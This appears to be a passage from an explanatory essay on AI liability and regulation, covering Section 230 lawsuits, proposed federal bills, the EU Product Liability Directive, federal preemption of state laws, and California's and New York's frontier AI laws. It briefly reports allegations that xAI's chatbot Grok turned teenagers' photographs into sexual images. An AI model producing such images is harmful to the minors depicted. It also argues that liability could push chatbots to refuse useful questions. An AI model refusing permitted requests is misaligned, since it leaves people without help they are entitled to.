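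It is still disputed whether Section 230 protects a company whose AI tool works on someone else's material. People who lost money in a share scam are suing Meta, alleging that its AI tools helped produce the scammers' advertisements. *AI Tools May 'Disrobe' Meta Of Section 230 Shield, Judge Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California found a factual dispute over how much the tools contributed. The court accepted that text or pictures chosen entirely by the algorithm could be Meta's own creation, which Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call unprecedented. A lawsuit by three Tennessee teenagers against Elon Musk's company xAI may be a harder test. They allege that its chatbot Grok turned their photographs into sexual images, according to *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits of Section 230* (Miller, 2026). The user supplied the photographs and the harmful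 request, as Miers's argument assumes, but Grok still made the pictures.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida did, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded promises that ChatGPT is safe, especially for children. Section 230 should be little help to OpenAI here, because the company made those promises itself. Iowa also has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims at once, and they could rule differently.

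### Should Congress create a new shield?

Three bills illustrate different ways Congress could settle liability for AI. The first, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2023, would have removed Section 230 protection from any claim involving generative AI. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that this would also have applied to a service's own use of AI. A forum that used AI to correct members' spelling might have become liable for libel in their posts. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

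In September 2025 Hawley and Richard Durbin proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. The mushroom case would then no longer be an obstacle to Lena's claim. In June, Senator Cynthia Lummis had introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from liability when a professional, such as a doctor, relies on their AI and makes a mistake. In return, developers would have to publish technical details of their models. The RISE Act would not affect Lena's claim, because she used the chatbot herself.

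Supporters of a broader liability shield worry about the cost of lawsuits, as defenders of Section 230 do. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer consider whether cases like Starbuck's could bring a wave of expensive lawsuits. Eric Goldman has argued that generative AI will struggle without the kind of legal protection the early web received. Liability could also make chatbots too cautious. A company pays when its chatbot's medical advice injures someone but earns little extra when the advice saves a life, so it has a reason to make the chatbot refuse to answer useful questions.

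However, a liability shield for chatbots would leave more victims without a remedy than Section 230 does. Someone defamed on a forum can try to sue the person who wrote the post, but when a chatbot invents the claim, there is no other author to sue. A chatbot's developer can also do more to prevent harm than a forum can, because it can test and retrain the model that writes every answer. The industry doesn't seem to need the help either, as investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since Wyden and Cox wrote that Section 230 does not cover it.

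If Congress does limit liability, it has better models than Section 230. In 1986 it protected vaccine makers from many lawsuits and set up a fund, paid for by a tax on vaccines, to compensate people injured by them. A similar arrangement could suit medical chatbots, which may help many people and seriously harm a few.

### Liability in Europe

The European Union has updated its existing Product Liability Directive to cover software, including AI. The revised directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The company remains responsible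 for defects that its later updates introduce.

If Lena lived in Germany, she would therefore have a better chance, but she could still face the mushroom problem, because the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled against a woman who had followed an Austrian newspaper's advice to treat pain with grated horseradish. The column said to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes, and she had a severe skin reaction. The court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company will probably compare its chatbot to the newspaper, while Lena would argue that the software itself was faulty.

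The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It does not cover harm to reputation, so Starbuck could not use it. It also exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the resulting damage.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove that a careless company's AI had caused other kinds of harm, including discrimination. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with those claims still depend on the separate laws of 27 countries.

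### Washington's attempts to block state laws

Lawsuits usually come after someone has been harmed. Several American states have also passed rules meant to prevent harm. The White House and some members of Congress have spent more than a year trying to override those rules, which is called preemption.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate removed the AI provision by 99 votes to 1. President Trump then acted without Congress, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts what followed. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband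 fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

EPIC, the privacy group, argued each time that neither a president nor an agency can simply cancel a state law. That is right about the executive order, which instructs federal officials. But threats of lawsuits and lost money can influence a state. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. xAI and the Justice Department sued to block it, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled. Federal pressure cannot be the whole explanation, since Colorado's governor had asked for changes when he signed the original.

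In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. The commission's theory is untested, and a court could reject it.

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits of leading developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

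Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, so Lena's claims would probably survive. On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which a state law would stand if it protected people better than the federal one. A floor is more likely than a freeze because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, as *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) points out.

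### California, New York and Illinois

Three state laws mainly cover the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They may not punish employees who raise concerns. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. The law follows much of the advice of Bommasani and colleagues, who recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm, but did not endorse any particular bill.

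New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar requirements for large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

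California's and New York's laws would not compensate Lena. They mainly address disasters, which California defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The fines go to the state. People who want compensation still have to sue under ordinary law, and a company that caused a large enough disaster might not be able to pay.

Supporters of preemption argue that a developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state ends up setting the rules for everyone. This is a serious objection to conflicting rules about what a model may say or do. It is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because a company can publish one safety plan and meet the shorter deadline everywhere, and because the two laws' main duties apply only to very large companies.

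A federal floor would be easy to apply to reporting deadlines. If Congress chose seven days, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand, and the federal deadline would replace California's 15 days. A state law that required audits but allowed slower reports would be harder to judge, and someone would need the authority to decide whether it was more protective overall.

### The pause on internet taxes

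People who want to block state AI laws often cite the internet policy of the 1990s. Senator Ted Cruz, who supported the ten-year proposal, praised the light regulation that Congress and President Clinton chose for the early internet, a policy set out in Clinton's 1997 *Framework*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" in which states would hold off on regulating AI, and cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a model.

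That act, which Wyden and Cox also wrote, stopped states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. It also banned taxes that singled out online commerce or charged the same sale twice. States could still tax ordinary online sales, within limits the Supreme Court had already set, and the act did not affect their laws on fraud, privacy and dangerous products. In 2002 California became the first state to require companies to tell people when hackers had stolen their data, and by 2018 every other state had followed. A pause that blocked safety rules for AI would go further than the 1998 act did.

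A tax is also safer to postpone than a rule that would prevent injuries. A state that waits three years to tax internet access can make up the lost revenue later, but it cannot make up for an injury in the same way.

Thierer has a closer precedent in private spaceflight. In 2004 Congress stopped federal regulators from setting most rules to protect the passengers of private spacecraft, and it has extended that restriction several times. But those passengers must sign a statement that they understand the risks, and regulators can still protect people on the ground. The frontier AI laws mostly concern risks to third parties, who are more like the people on the ground than the passengers.

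Congress's 2003 spam law is a better example of preemption from the internet's history. It overrode California's stricter rule, but spammers mostly ignored the federal law, so the example does little to support the case for preemption.

### Kurbalija's two events of February 1996

In CircleID's *Thirty Years of Original Sin of Digital and AI Governance*, Jovan Kurbalija, who directs the diplomatic training organisation DiploFoundation, traces the habit of exempting technology from ordinary law to 8 February 1996. On that day, President Clinton signed Section 230 into law, and the writer John Perry Barlow published a declaration in Davos telling governments that they had no authority over cyberspace. Kurbalija thinks the two ideas reinforced each other, because if the internet was a separate world, it seemed natural to give its companies separate rules. He argues that AI companies have inherited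 this privilege, and that anyone who creates and profits from a technology should answer for its foreseeable effects.

Kurbalija overstates the legal part of his case. He writes that Section 230 protects AI companies, but the legislators who wrote the law deny this, and Google did not raise it in response to Starbuck's lawsuit. Such protection was also not new in 1996, since telephone companies already had something similar. Kurbalija's point about attitudes is more persuasive, because officials still treat the light regulation of the 1990s as the natural starting point for AI.

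Thierer and others who favour waiting reply that early rules tend to target the wrong problems. Two good examples support them. Exon's 1996 ban on indecent material addressed pornography and did nothing about impersonation or tracking. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act concentrated on uses such as screening job applicants, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford, doubts that the internet is much of a guide to AI. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, he points out that people in the 1990s wanted one shared internet, whereas hardly anyone wants one shared AI.

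The argument against early rules is weaker when applied to liability. A legislator who writes a detailed safety rule has to predict what will go wrong, but a judge in a negligence case asks whether the company should have foreseen harm that has already happened. Kurbalija mainly wants companies to be liable under ordinary law, which governments could allow while leaving the technical rules for later.

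### Which choices would be hard to undo

States can easily change a reporting deadline or a fine, and Colorado replaced its whole law before the original took effect. Early rulings by trial judges are also fairly easy to correct, but the first appeals court decisions on chatbots could last much longer. A single panel decided *Zeran* in 1997, and courts across the country still follow it.

Immunity would probably be the hardest choice to reverse. Congress has cut back Section 230 substantially only once in thirty years. After companies have designed and priced their products assuming that injured users cannot sue, they will fight to keep that protection, and the users it would harm in the future do not yet know they will be harmed.

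A temporary freeze on state AI laws could also outlast its deadline. Congress kept extending its three-year pause on internet taxes and made it permanent in 2016. Congress could reduce this risk by starting any freeze only when federal safety rules take effect and ending it if those rules lapse.
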